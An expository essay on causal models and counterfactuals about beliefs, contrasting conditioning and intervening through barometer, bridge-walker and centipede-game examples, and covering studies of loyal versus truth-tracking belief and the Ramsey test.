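# Counterfactuals about beliefs: conditioning on a mental state, intervening on it, and lying as an experimental manipulation

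## Background: causal models and three ways to suppose that something was different

Counterfactuals about beliefs are claims about what would happen if someone believed something she does not in fact believe. For example, would Ana get lost on her walk if she believed the bridge ahead was rotten? Suppose the bridge is sound, and walkers who distrust it take a long detour through the woods. One way to answer is to imagine finding out that Ana does think the bridge is rotten. Most people who look at the bridge can see that it is sound, so her belief suggests that she is careless, and a careless walker may well get lost in the woods. Another way is to imagine that a stranger has falsely told her the bridge is rotten. Ana now has the same belief, but it doesn't suggest that she is careless, and she would probably follow the signposts on the detour as well as she usually does.

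The answer depends on how Ana came to hold the belief, which the question doesn't specify. Questions about physical things can be ambiguous in the same way. "What if the barometer had read low?" could refer to a day when the weather brought the needle down or a day when somebody pushed it down. The theory that distinguishes these readings was developed largely in statistics, economics and computer science, and it is easier to learn from physical examples like this one than from examples about minds.

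### Causal models

A variable is anything that can take more than one value: whether the air pressure is low or high, how far a gas tap is open, whether Ana believes that the bridge is rotten. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each, which fixes how the variable's value depends on its direct causes and on chance. The approach goes back to the 1920s and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Much of its present form comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Written out, a rule looks like this:

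V = f(direct causes of V, U)

Here U stands for everything that affects V but that the model leaves unexplained. Each variable has its own U. Together the U's make up the background conditions, and their values determine the value of every variable in the model. Assigning probabilities to the background conditions therefore also determines the probabilities of all the other variables. Researchers usually draw the model as a diagram, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

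James Woodward uses a simple model of the weather in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (2007). Air pressure affects both the reading of a barometer and whether a storm comes, but the barometer and the storm have no effect on each other. We can calculate with the model by inventing some numbers. Suppose the pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer reads low on 95% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. Storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days.

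### Finding a low reading and causing one

Conditioning on a variable means supposing that one has found it to have a certain value, and updating one's beliefs about everything connected with it, its causes included. Take 1,000 days. On 300 of them the pressure is low, and 285 of those show a low reading. The other 700 days add 35 false low readings. Somebody who looks at the barometer and finds it low is therefore looking at one of 320 days, and on 285 of these the pressure really is low. The chance of a storm comes to

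P(storm | low reading) = (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.32 ≈ 0.72

Intervening on a variable means supposing that something from outside has set it, so that its usual causes no longer determine it and its value is no longer evidence about them. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). In the model, one replaces the rule for X with X = x and leaves every other rule unchanged. The Stanford entry gives the example of a gas grill whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. A cook who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame directly. The flame still affects how the meat cooks, but its size is no longer evidence about the position of the gas knob.

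Pushing the needle of the barometer down is an intervention in this sense. The needle now reads low on every day, whatever the pressure, so the low reading picks out no special group of days:

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Storms occur 31% of the time, and pushing the barometer's needle to a low reading leaves that figure unchanged because the push doesn't affect the weather. When the reading is low and nobody has touched the needle, the probability of a storm is 72%. The whole difference arises because an untouched needle's low reading is evidence about the air pressure.

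Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, describes conditioning and intervening as two ways of moving weight, where probability is a weight spread over possible days. Supposing a low reading rules out all the days with a high one, and both operations move the weight of those days to the days that remain. Conditioning spreads it over all the remaining days in proportion to the weight they already have. Most low-reading days are low-pressure days, so they receive most of it. Intervening moves the weight of each excluded day only to remaining days with the same past, which here means the same air pressure. The 665 days in 1,000 on which pressure and reading are both high become days with a low reading and a pressure that is still high. The probability of low pressure, a low reading and a storm together is 0.228, and the probability of high pressure, a low reading and a storm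 together is 0.0035. Conditioning divides both by 0.32, the overall chance of a low reading. Intervening divides each by the chance of a low reading at that pressure, 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second, which gives 0.24 and 0.07, for a total of 0.31 again.

Using the 72% to decide what to do would be a mistake. Pearl remarks that people who reasoned this way would tamper with barometers to prevent storms and avoid the doctor to lower their chance of being seriously ill. The same mistake is possible when the variable is something a person does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has an unnoticed potassium deficiency on a fifth of her days. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas and to give her migraines. If somebody learns that she has eaten a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 65%. If she makes herself eat one, it is 26%, the same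 as if she made herself not eat one, because eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency but does not cause migraines.

Woodward requires that an intervention on a variable affect the outcome only through that variable. Lowering the air pressure to bring the barometer needle down would violate this requirement, because the pressure also affects storms independently of the needle. An experimenter who did this would get a low reading and more storms, and might conclude that barometers cause storms. Letting a randomising device decide where to set the needle would meet the requirement. On his account, whether something counts as an intervention depends on its causal features, not on whether it is a natural process or a deliberate human act.

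### Counterfactuals in three steps

Both figures concern a day about which we know only the barometer reading. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, if the barometer read high yesterday and no storm came, we can ask whether there would have been a storm if somebody had pushed the needle down.

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure with three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened. The second, action, is to set the variable by replacing its rule. The third, prediction, is to recompute everything else using those background conditions and the altered rules.

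For yesterday, the first step makes high pressure almost certain (about 99.5%). It also establishes that the pressure and the other factors affecting the weather, whatever their values, together produced a calm day. The second step sets the needle to low. The third step works out whether there is a storm, which depends only on the pressure and the storm's own chance factor. Moving the needle changes neither, so the day stays calm and the probability of a storm is zero.

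Answering 31% here would be a mistake because it ignores what is known about yesterday. Answering 10% would be a less obvious mistake. One gets roughly that figure by inferring the pressure from the evidence and then letting chance decide again whether a storm comes. The correct procedure keeps both the pressure and the chance factors as they were yesterday.

Holding luck fixed can require more knowledge than anybody has. Consider whether a storm would have come on a calm day with certainly high pressure if the pressure had been low. Some days would bring a storm at low pressure only, some at high pressure only, some at either and some at neither. A calm day with high pressure must be either a day that storms at low pressure only or a day that never storms, and the answer depends on how common each is. The storm probabilities of 80% at low pressure and 10% at high pressure do not settle that.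 If no day storms at high pressure only, then 70% of days storm at low pressure only and 20% never do, so the answer is 70/90, or 78%. If every day that would storm at high pressure would be calm at low pressure, the shares are 80% and 10%, and the answer is 80/90, or 89%. The answer is 80% only if the chance factors at the two pressures are independent of each other.

The range can be much wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer, in a population where 11% of exposed people and 6% of unexposed people develop the disease. The probability that he would have escaped cancer without the exposure is between 45% and 100%, so a court cannot determine from those two rates whether the exposure "more probably than not" made the difference. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns more generally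 that the answer to a counterfactual question depends heavily on the details of the model, including exactly how chance enters it.

All three operations are versions of one procedure, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out. The full procedure has three steps, which are abduction (inferring from the evidence), action (setting the variable) and prediction. Conditioning omits the action, and intervening omits the abduction. When both are present, abduction must come first, because the evidence comes from the actual world, where nobody set the variable. If a doctor gives a patient a drug and then sees that she has not recovered, the probability that she recovered is zero. If the doctor instead knows only that a patient did not recover, and asks whether she would have recovered with the drug, the failure to recover is evidence about the patient. She may never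 have had the drug, or her immune system may be weak, and both possibilities affect the answer.

### What to hold fixed

To suppose that something was different, we have to hold some facts fixed and let others change. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Pearl attributes the difference to whether we hold Kennedy's death fixed. For the first sentence, we keep the death as a known fact and add that Oswald wasn't the killer, so someone else must have been. For the second, we go back to before the shooting, remove Oswald, and let events unfold without assuming that Kennedy dies.

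A question that is clearly about what would have happened can still be read in two ways. If the background conditions and the rules determine everything, then for one thing to have been different, either a rule must have failed or the background conditions must have differed. Pearl's procedure breaks a rule and keeps the background conditions. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) work out the alternative, which keeps the rules and changes the background conditions as little as possible. This lets the supposition change one's view of what came before the supposed event, which philosophers call backtracking.

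Their example has three quantities. X is a chance term, Y is X plus a second chance term, and Z is X plus Y plus a third. All three chance terms average zero. In the case at hand X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the chance terms for Y and Z must have been 1 and −1. If an intervention had set Y to 3, X would still have been 1, and Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Someone who backtracks instead has to explain how Y could have reached 3 under the original rules. If X had been 2, Z would have been 4. If Y's own chance term had been larger, Z would have been 3, and if the two share the change equally, Z is 3.5. The two simpler operations don't use the values observed in this case. If we know nothing else about a case, learning that Y is 3 leads us to expect a Z of 4.5, while setting Y to 3 leads us to expect 3.

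Backtracking is a legitimate way to answer questions about how the past must have been for the present to be different. Doctors and mechanics ask such questions when they look for the cause of a problem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard backtracking and interventional counterfactuals as suited to different tasks, but the same sentence can be true on one interpretation and false on the other. As Woodward observes, "if the barometer reading were low, then the storm would occur" is true if one reasons back from the reading to the air pressure and then forward to the weather, but false if one imagines an intervention setting the reading.

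The statistics help little with this choice, as a puzzle about a coin shows. A fair coin has already landed and lies under a cup. A woman guesses heads, lifts the cup and sees tails. How would the coin have landed if she had guessed tails? If one holds the coin fixed and changes only her guess, the answer is obviously still tails. But one could instead hold fixed the fact that her guess did not match the coin, and then the coin must have landed heads.

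This is silly, but explaining why is harder than it looks. The coin lands heads half the time whatever she guesses, and her guess is right half the time whether she guesses heads or tails. Neither the coin nor the match varies with the guess, so someone with only a long record of guesses and outcomes would have no reason to treat the coin and the match differently. They differ in the causal model, where the toss determines how the coin lands, and the guess and the coin together determine whether they match. An intervention on the guess therefore leaves the coin as it is and changes the match.

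A conjuror could replace the toss. Before each round, the conjuror decides at random whether the guess will be right, then hears the guess and turns the coin under the cup to match that decision. The record of guesses and outcomes would look the same, but the silly answer, that the coin would have shown heads if the woman had guessed tails, would now be correct.

### The bridge

If we replace the needle with a belief, we can either hold fixed how well the person judges things or treat the strange belief as evidence about their judgment. We need numbers to calculate with Ana's case, so we assume that the bridge is sound and that 10% of the walkers who come to it are careless, meaning they have a lasting tendency to form beliefs and make choices badly. The other 90% are careful. Everyone who believes the bridge is rotten takes the detour, and everyone else crosses. Nobody gets lost on the bridge.

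| | Careful walkers | Careless walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all walkers | 90% | 10% |
| Believe the bridge is rotten | 2% | 50% |
| Get lost if they take the detour | 10% | 60% |

Ana is one of these walkers, and she believes that the bridge is sound. Carelessness, like air pressure in the weather example, is a common cause. It makes a walker more likely to believe falsely that the bridge is unsound, and also more likely to get lost. The belief is like the needle, except that it also affects the outcome. Pushing the needle down can't cause a storm, because no arrow runs from the needle to the storm. But an arrow does run from the belief to getting lost, by way of the detour, so a careful walker who came to distrust the bridge would run a risk that she does not run now. Conditioning on the belief mixes that risk with what the belief reveals about the walker, while intervening on the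 belief isolates the risk.

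## Conditioning on a belief: what it reveals about the believer

Ana believes that the bridge is sound. Once we know this, we can't condition on her believing that it is rotten, because we know she doesn't. We can condition on that belief only before we learn her opinion, when she is just a walker coming up the path and we have only the figures for walkers in general. We can then ask how likely she is to get lost if it turns out that she thinks the bridge is rotten.

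### Working back from the belief

To answer, we list whatever could have produced such a belief. The bridge may really be rotten. The walker may have misleading evidence, such as a forged safety report. She may be silly, as the careless walkers are. Or she may come from a village that fell out with the council over the bridge, where everyone calls it rotten out of loyalty to the neighbours. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each cause once we know that the belief is there:

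P(cause | belief) = P(belief | cause) × P(cause) / P(belief)

A cause becomes more probable if the belief is more common where that cause is present than among walkers generally. The last step is to use the new probabilities to update the probabilities of everything else those causes affect.

In the bridge example we know that the bridge is sound. If we leave out forgers and feuding villages for now, a walker who believes it is rotten is either careless or a careful person who slipped. Out of 1,000 walkers, 900 are careful, and 18 of them believe the bridge is rotten. Of the 100 careless walkers, 50 believe it. So 68 walkers, or 6.8%, hold the false belief, and 50 of those 68, or 74%, are careless. Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that a walker is careless are 1 to 9 before we learn what she believes. The belief is 25 times as common among careless walkers as among careful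 ones (50% against 2%), so the odds become 25 to 9.

All 68 take the detour. About 30 of the 50 careless walkers and about 2 of the 18 careful ones get lost on it, which is 47% of the group. A walker whose opinion we don't know has only about a 3% chance of getting lost, since most walkers cross the bridge, where nobody gets lost.

Conditioning on a belief also changes the probability of things that the belief could not have influenced. Suppose that 95% of careful walkers and 40% of careless ones packed a map the night before. About 90% of all walkers then have a map, but only 55% of those who think the bridge is rotten do. They formed that opinion at the bridge, so it can't have affected what they packed the night before. But it is evidence that they are careless, and careless walkers are less likely to pack a map.

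We could draw these conclusions only because we knew that the bridge was sound. Suppose we have never seen it, and that one bridge in ten on such paths is rotten. When a bridge is rotten, 95% of careful walkers and 60% of careless ones believe that it is. The walker's belief that the bridge is rotten is now evidence about the bridge as well as about her. It raises the probability that the bridge is rotten from 10% to 60%, and the probability that she is careless only to 33%. If we then look and find the bridge sound, the probability that she is careless rises to 74%. If we find it rotten, that probability falls to 7%, lower than before we heard her opinion.

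Conditioning on new information preserves any certainty compatible with it, a result whose proof *The Method of Thought Experiments* (2024) credits to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. So someone who is certain that the bridge is sound stays certain on hearing that Ana thinks otherwise, and has to explain her belief by something about her or what she was told.

### A forged safety report

Now suppose a forger on the path gives one walker in ten, chosen at random, a convincing report that the bridge is rotten. If the report persuades 90% of the careful walkers who receive it and 98% of the careless ones, and everyone else forms an opinion as before, then 1,520 out of 10,000 walkers believe that the bridge is rotten, and 548 of those believers are careless. That is 36%, about half the earlier figure, simply because we know a forger is on the path.

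Next we look in the walker's rucksack. If the report is there, she belongs to a group of 908 believers, 98 of whom are careless, so the probability that she is careless drops to 11%, hardly more than for any other walker. Her chance of getting lost on the detour drops to 15%. If the report is not there, the probability that she is careless goes back up to 74%.

Statisticians call this explaining away. The forger picked people at random, so among all walkers, those with the report are just as likely to be careless as those without it. Among walkers who hold the belief, however, the report and carelessness are rival explanations for it, so finding one makes the other less probable.

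The forged report clears her of carelessness only to the extent that it would have fooled careful people too. Suppose it misspells "engineer", and convinces 20% of careful walkers and 90% of careless ones. Careless readers are then 4.5 times as likely as careful ones to believe the bridge is rotten. If 10% of walkers are careless, the probability that a reader who believes it is careless is 33%.

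### What is different about a belief

The same arithmetic applies to objects without minds. If a careless workshop makes 10% of all pressure gauges, and half of its gauges stick, compared with 2% of other gauges, then there is a 74% chance that a stuck gauge came from that workshop. Learning that somebody had hit the gauge with a hammer would remove this evidence against the workshop, just as the forged report removes the evidence against the walker.

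Unlike most physical states, a belief represents the world as being a particular way, so it can be true or false. Telling whether a crack in a plank is unusual, and what would have produced it, requires knowledge of timber. But anyone who can inspect the bridge can find out whether the walker's belief that it is rotten is true. If the belief is false, that is evidence about how the walker formed it, which is why the probability of carelessness was 74% for the false belief and 7% for the true one.

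A gauge reading can be wrong, somewhat as a belief can, because the maker printed a scale on the gauge. But we can also compare a belief with the evidence the person had. A walker who trusts an expert forgery has a false belief but reasoned well, while one who decides the bridge is unsafe because of a dream has reasoned badly, even if the bridge is rotten. A false belief is a useful sign of bad judgement when good evidence is easy to get, as it is for anyone standing in front of the bridge, but a much weaker sign when it isn't. Game theorists face a similar inference when a player they had assumed to be rational makes an irrational move.

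### Beliefs held out of loyalty

The people of the feuding village pose a different difficulty, because they may have looked at the bridge, reason perfectly well, and still call it rotten. Psychologists and philosophers have suggested that such attitudes serve a different purpose from ordinary beliefs. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) tested whether ordinary people make this distinction when they think about others. They call a belief epistemic if its main purpose is to track the truth, and non-epistemic if it mainly serves another purpose, such as showing allegiance or keeping up one's spirits. Their three studies had 1,843 participants, all US adults.

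In the first study, participants read stories about people's beliefs. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from the charity he worked for. In both versions of the story, Adam believes that John didn't steal the money. In the epistemic version, he believes this because the rumour doesn't fit what he knows about John, and strong evidence would change his mind. In the non-epistemic version, he believes it because he wants to be a loyal friend, and even strong evidence would not easily change his mind. Participants then said whether Adam "thinks" or "believes" that John is innocent, whether it is natural to put a probability on his belief, and whether he "decided to believe" it or "decided whether to believe" it.

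The loyal version multiplied the odds of choosing "believes" by about 2.4, of choosing "decided to believe" by about 2.7, and of rejecting a probability by about 1.7. Participants did not rate the loyal characters as significantly more certain than the others, and all three differences remained after Vesga and colleagues adjusted for certainty.

The second study tested the reverse inference. Two people agree, for example, that there is alien life on Earth, but one says "I believe" and the other says "I think", or one states it flatly and the other gives it a 98% chance. Participants expected the person who said "I think" or gave a probability to care more about accuracy and to be more willing to change their mind given evidence.

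The third study asked which speaker was more likely to take certain actions. Some actions succeed only if the belief behind them is true, such as anonymously donating $1,000 to research on threats from aliens. Others work as signals whether or not the belief is true, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants associated the first kind with the epistemic speaker more than they did the second kind, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. But on average they still thought the non-epistemic speaker was more likely to take either kind of action, probably because that speaker sounded more certain.

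Loyalty is therefore another possible cause of the belief, like forged reports, and it weakens the inference to silliness. Suppose that a tenth of the walkers come from the feuding village, that carelessness is no more common there than elsewhere, and that all the villagers say and believe that the bridge is rotten. If there is no forger, 34% of the people who hold the belief are careless, compared with 74% without the villagers. The belief also predicts behaviour less well. If the villagers say the bridge is rotten but walk over it anyway, only about 18% of the believers get lost, compared with 47% without the villagers.

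One could object that forming beliefs out of loyalty is itself a way of forming them badly, but the fault may still be narrow. A villager who refuses to believe anything good about the council's bridge may read signposts as well as anyone, so her poor judgement about the bridge gives us no reason to distrust her judgement in the woods. Vesga and colleagues make a related point about people who contradict themselves. Somebody who believes that God created human beings and thinks that they evolved may be keeping two kinds of attitude apart, and the beliefs she uses to make predictions may be consistent with each other.

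Whether people regard loyal belief as a fault depends partly on how one reads the findings. Participants might recognise only one kind of belief and see loyalty as distorting it. They might also see the loyal attitude as something that merely passes for a belief, or as an ordinary belief with extra features. The researchers didn't design their studies to decide between these readings, but they cite earlier experiments in which many people said that a character ought to hold the more loyal belief and judged it better justified than the one the evidence supported. That result fits poorly with the idea that loyalty distorts belief. The differences found in the studies are fairly small and concern what American adults infer about other people's beliefs. The fact that people draw the distinction is only indirect evidence that minds contain two kinds of belief.

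### Supposing a fact and supposing that one believes it

When people reason about themselves, they can easily confuse supposing that something is true with supposing that they believe it. Ana believes the bridge is sound and is about to cross it. She can see that if it is rotten, she will fall through, but if she believes it is rotten, she will take the detour and stay dry.

The confusion has a history in the theory of conditionals. In a 1929 footnote, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that two people who argue about "if p, will q?" add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and then argue about q. Many later writers turned this into a test, which says that you should accept "if p, then q" if you would accept q on coming to accept p. A well-known kind of counterexample comes from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test* (Willer 2010) gives the version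 "If Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it". This is a sensible thing to say, because Sally is clever. But the test rejects it, because anybody who came to accept that Sally was deceiving them would also accept that they believed it.

In *Ramsey + Moore = God*, Chalmers and Hájek combined the Ramsey test with G. E. Moore's observation that it is irrational to accept "p, and I don't believe p", even though such sentences are often true. A rational person who accepts p and considers whether she believes it has to say yes, so by the test she should accept "if p, then I believe p". A rational person who accepts that she believes p and considers whether p is true has to accept p, so she should also accept "if I believe p, then p". Since p could be anything, she should accept every sentence of both forms. The first set implies that she believes every truth and the second that she is never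 wrong, so rational people would have to credit themselves with the knowledge of a god.

Chalmers and Hájek blame the test and find a better one in Ramsey's next sentence. There Ramsey describes people as fixing their degrees of belief in q given p, so we can accept "if p, then q" when the conditional probability of q given p is high. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with friends as clever as Sally, 100 have a friend who is deceiving them, and 5 of these believe it. Of the other 900, 9 wrongly believe they are being deceived. Given that the friend is deceiving them, the probability that they believe it is 5% and the probability that they don't is 95%, so Thomason's sentence is acceptable. Given that they believe it, the probability that it is true is 5 in 14, or 36%, so this test doesn't imply that anyone is omniscient or infallible.

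Leitgeb (2010), in *God 2 Moore = Ramsey*, agrees that the criticised test is wrong but considers it a good approximation for many purposes. He argues that a test without probabilities can also work if it is based on what follows on the supposition of p rather than on what one would accept after coming to believe p. He thinks a test with probabilities has a similar problem if one takes the probability of q given p to be the confidence one would have in q after coming to believe p, since anybody who came to believe that Sally was deceiving them would be nearly certain that they believed it.

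Willer proves that supposing something cannot amount to entering the state of believing it. When someone who accepts Thomason's sentence supposes that Sally is deceiving her, her supposition includes the claim that she doesn't believe it. If supposing were a state of belief, she would also hold, like any reflective believer, that she does believe it. Her supposition would then contradict itself, but there is nothing contradictory about Sally deceiving her.

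Willer also argues that modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if p, then q" and p to q, is invalid. He says a rational person should reject the claim "Sally is deceiving me and I don't believe it". Together with Thomason's sentence and modus ponens, this rejection would let the person conclude that Sally is honest merely because she is clever. That conclusion is plainly wrong, but we can avoid it without giving up modus ponens. A person can refuse to accept a claim without holding that it is false, and someone who knows that clever friends sometimes deceive people has good reason to think the claim about Sally might be true.

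Swanson, in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, tries to keep more of the standard analysis. Someone can easily suppose that it is raining and that she doesn't accept that it is, and conclude that she won't look for her umbrella and will get wet. Meanwhile, she is aware of accepting, for the sake of argument, that it is raining, which seems to contradict what she has supposed. Swanson answers that people keep the content of a supposition separate from their awareness of making it. Otherwise, he observes, supposing that it is raining would be no different from supposing that it is raining and that one believes it.

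Soria Ruiz (2017), in *Thomason (Un)conditionals*, gives an office example with more at stake. If a new employee's colleagues hate her, life will probably go on as it has for the past two weeks, but if she learns that they hate her, she may quit. He also notes that the puzzle disappears when the sentence is about someone outside the conversation. We can add to our own knowledge that Alice's colleagues hate her without being tempted to think that Alice knows. He proposes that sentences like Thomason's aren't really conditionals, because they are used to claim ignorance whether or not the "if" part is true.

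Ana's case is easier because she is such a third person for us. Conditioning on the state of the bridge is plainly different from conditioning on her opinion of it. If we haven't seen the bridge, learning that it is rotten would leave the probability that she is careless at 10%, but learning that she thinks it is rotten would raise that probability to 33%.

### Predicting people and deciding what to tell them

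Conditioning is the right way to predict what will happen to the people we actually meet. Suppose a walker phones her family to say that the bridge looks rotten and she is taking the detour. If the bridge is known to be sound, a rescue team should use the 47% figure, because her mistake is evidence about her judgement. An insurer or a worried relative should do the same, and should revise the figure if they learn of a forged report or a village feud.

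Conditioning on a belief is the wrong way to work out what would have happened to Ana if she had believed something else but her judgment had been just as good. According to *The Method of Thought Experiments*, the philosopher David Lewis considered and rejected a test for counterfactuals in which one imagines learning for certain that the "if" part is true and revises one's beliefs accordingly. The possibilities that are most probable given the supposition need not be the ones closest to how things actually are. Most people who distrust a sound bridge are careless, but the nearest situation in which Ana distrusts it may be one where somebody has misled her.

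The same mistake can lead to bad decisions about what to say to people. Suppose a ranger wants to keep the bridge empty for a day and thinks of telling every walker that it is rotten. In his records, 47% of the people who believed this got lost. But most of those people were careless, whereas most of the walkers he would be lying to are careful. If they all believed him and otherwise walked as they usually do, about 15% would get lost (90 careful walkers and 60 careless ones in every 1,000), which is about a third of the rate in his records. That may well still be reason enough to drop the plan.

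He could make the opposite mistake with the walkers who already distrust the bridge. Most of them are careless, so he might hope that persuading them the bridge is sound would make them more sensible. Persuading them would get them across, but they would be just as careless at the next fork in the path.

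## Supposing that a rational agent acts irrationally

In a game, the choice between conditioning on strange behaviour and intervening on it can change what a rational player should do. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop a game or let it continue. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and the game ends after her second turn whatever she does.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
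|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at her second turn | 5 | 3 |
| Ann continues at her second turn | 4 | 6 |

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced games of this type, called centipede games, in the early 1980s. The usual analysis, backward induction, starts from the end. At her second turn, Ann would rather stop with 5 than continue for 4. Bob can work this out, so he expects 3 from continuing and prefers to stop with 4. Ann can work that out too, so she expects 1 from continuing and stops at once with 2.

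Ann and Bob would both have done better if the game had reached Ann's second turn. A bigger problem for the theory is that the argument for stopping at once relies on what Bob would do if Ann continued, yet the same argument implies that a rational Ann never continues. If Bob does get a turn, something he assumed about Ann was false, and he has to decide what.

### What Bob should make of Ann's move

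Bob might think Ann continued by mistake. In 1975 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed analysing games as if each player's hand might tremble and make the wrong move, with a small probability at every turn, and then letting that probability shrink towards zero. The mistakes are independent, so if they happen 1% of the time, Bob expects Ann to stop at her second turn with probability 99%, whatever she did at her first. Continuing is then worth about 3.03 to him, so he plans to stop. Ann therefore expects about 1.04 from continuing, and she stops at her first turn.

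If Ann's first move was an independent slip, it works like an intervention. It gives no evidence about her judgement, just as a barometer needle pushed by hand gives no evidence about the weather.

Bob might instead think that Ann is silly, like the careless walkers. If this makes her continue again with probability q, continuing is worth

3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q

to him, which exceeds the 4 he gets by stopping when q is more than one third. To estimate q he conditions on her first move, using Bayes' rule as we did with the walker's belief. A few silly players are enough to change his mind. Suppose one Ann in 200 always continues, and the others continue only when they slip, 1% of the time. Out of 20,000 Anns, 100 are silly and 199 slip at their first turn. A third of the Anns who give Bob a turn are therefore silly. Allowing for second slips, q is about 34%, which is just enough for him to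 continue.

In longer games, slips soon become a poor explanation for why a player keeps continuing. Three slips in a row have a probability of one in a million. If one player in 10,000 always continues, a player who has continued three times is about 100 times as likely to be one of those players as to have slipped three times.

If Bob reasons like this, a rational Ann can exploit him. She continues, he takes her for a silly player and continues as well, and she stops with 5 instead of 2. But Bob may expect this. Suppose that 10% of Anns are silly and always continue, leaving slips aside. If every rational Ann imitated them, continuing would be no evidence of silliness, and Bob would stop. He would continue if no rational Ann did, because continuing would then prove silliness. In equilibrium, two in nine rational Anns continue. Out of 100 Anns, 20 rational and 10 silly ones then give Bob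 a turn, so q is one third and he is indifferent. If he continues a quarter of the time, a rational Ann who imitates the silly ones gets 5 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 2, the same as stopping at once. So she gains nothing by pretending to be silly against an opponent who allows for it, unless more than a third of players are silly, in which case Bob continues anyway and she gets 5.

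Bob conditions on Ann's move because he wants to know what sort of person she is. Ann already knows that, so she should treat her move as an intervention and ask what it would cause, including any wrong conclusion Bob might draw about her.

Before deciding that Ann is silly, Bob could ask whether her move makes sense. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because many of his friends are level-headed and afraid of heights, so it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that they all went crazy at the same time. Bob could reason in the same way. Ann gave up a certain payoff of 2, which makes sense if she expected him to continue and planned to stop at her next turn with 5. If so, her judgement is sound but she was wrong about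 Bob, and he should stop now because she will stop at her next turn.

Game theorists call this forward induction. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) interpret it as a set of assumptions about how players revise their beliefs. Their central notion is strong belief, where a player keeps believing something, such as that the others are rational, for as long as the evidence allows. They also give conditions of this kind under which players reach the backward induction outcome, even though Bob's reason for stopping is quite different from Selten's.

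### The dispute over backward induction

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that players with common knowledge of rationality reach the backward induction outcome. Common knowledge means that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann's players are also rational in a strong sense, which he calls substantive, meaning that they would choose rationally at every one of their turns, including turns they know will never come.

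Philip Reny and Cristina Bicchieri had argued that this much knowledge undermines the reasoning it is supposed to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) goes through their argument for a game with the same three turns. Ann stops at once if both players are rational, each knows that the other is, and Ann knows that Bob knows that she is. If Bob also knows what Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop at once and that he will never get a turn. If he gets one anyway, he must give up some of his beliefs. Common knowledge of rationality therefore can't last until Bob's turn, yet the argument for stopping at once depends on how he would reason at that turn.

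The economist Ken Binmore had attacked backward induction in 1987, claiming that rational players would not necessarily follow it once somebody had departed from it. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he says he believes this claim is now generally accepted, and he disputes Aumann's defence of backward induction. If Binmore is right, Ann can't be sure that continuing would leave her with 1.

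Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls the argument that common knowledge undermines itself unsound, and also offers a way around it. He shows that in centipede games, the players need only start with common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the turns that actually come for Ann to stop at her first turn. If the last turn that could come were Ann's second, she would stop there, so Bob would get 3 and should have stopped a turn earlier. If it were Bob's, he would stop there, so Ann would get 1 and should have stopped a turn earlier. The last turn that can come is therefore Ann's first. This proof doesn't depend on what anyone would do at a turn that never comes. But it applies only to players who have the common knowledge, and if Bob gets a turn, he learns that they didn't have it.

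The proof also depends on judging Bob by what he knows when he chooses. Aumann describes a case in which Bob can't tell, before play begins, which of two strategies Ann has adopted. One is to continue at her first turn and stop at her second. The other is to stop at her first turn, though she would continue at a second turn if she had one. Bob plans to continue, and before play he doesn't know that this is a mistake, because continuing would be better at his turn if Ann had the second strategy. But she gives him a turn only if she has the first strategy, so once he has a turn, he knows that he should stop. If we required only that players not choose against what they knew before play, Ann and Bob could have common knowledge of their rationality and both continue.

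In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recounts a discussion in which Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Halpern shows that both theorems are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if this turn came, she would choose rationally" differently.

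The encyclopedia entry illustrates Stalnaker's result with a game of Halpern's that has the same order of moves. Both players get 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at her second turn, and 3 if everyone continues. By backward induction, everyone continues. Now suppose Ann stops at once because she correctly believes that Bob would stop, although she would continue at her second turn if it came. Whether it would be rational for Bob to stop depends on what he would believe about Ann if he got a turn. If his beliefs about her stay as they were, he knows she will continue, and stopping would be foolish because he would get 1 instead of 3. If her surprising first move makes him fear that she will stop at her second turn and leave him with 0, stopping can be rational.

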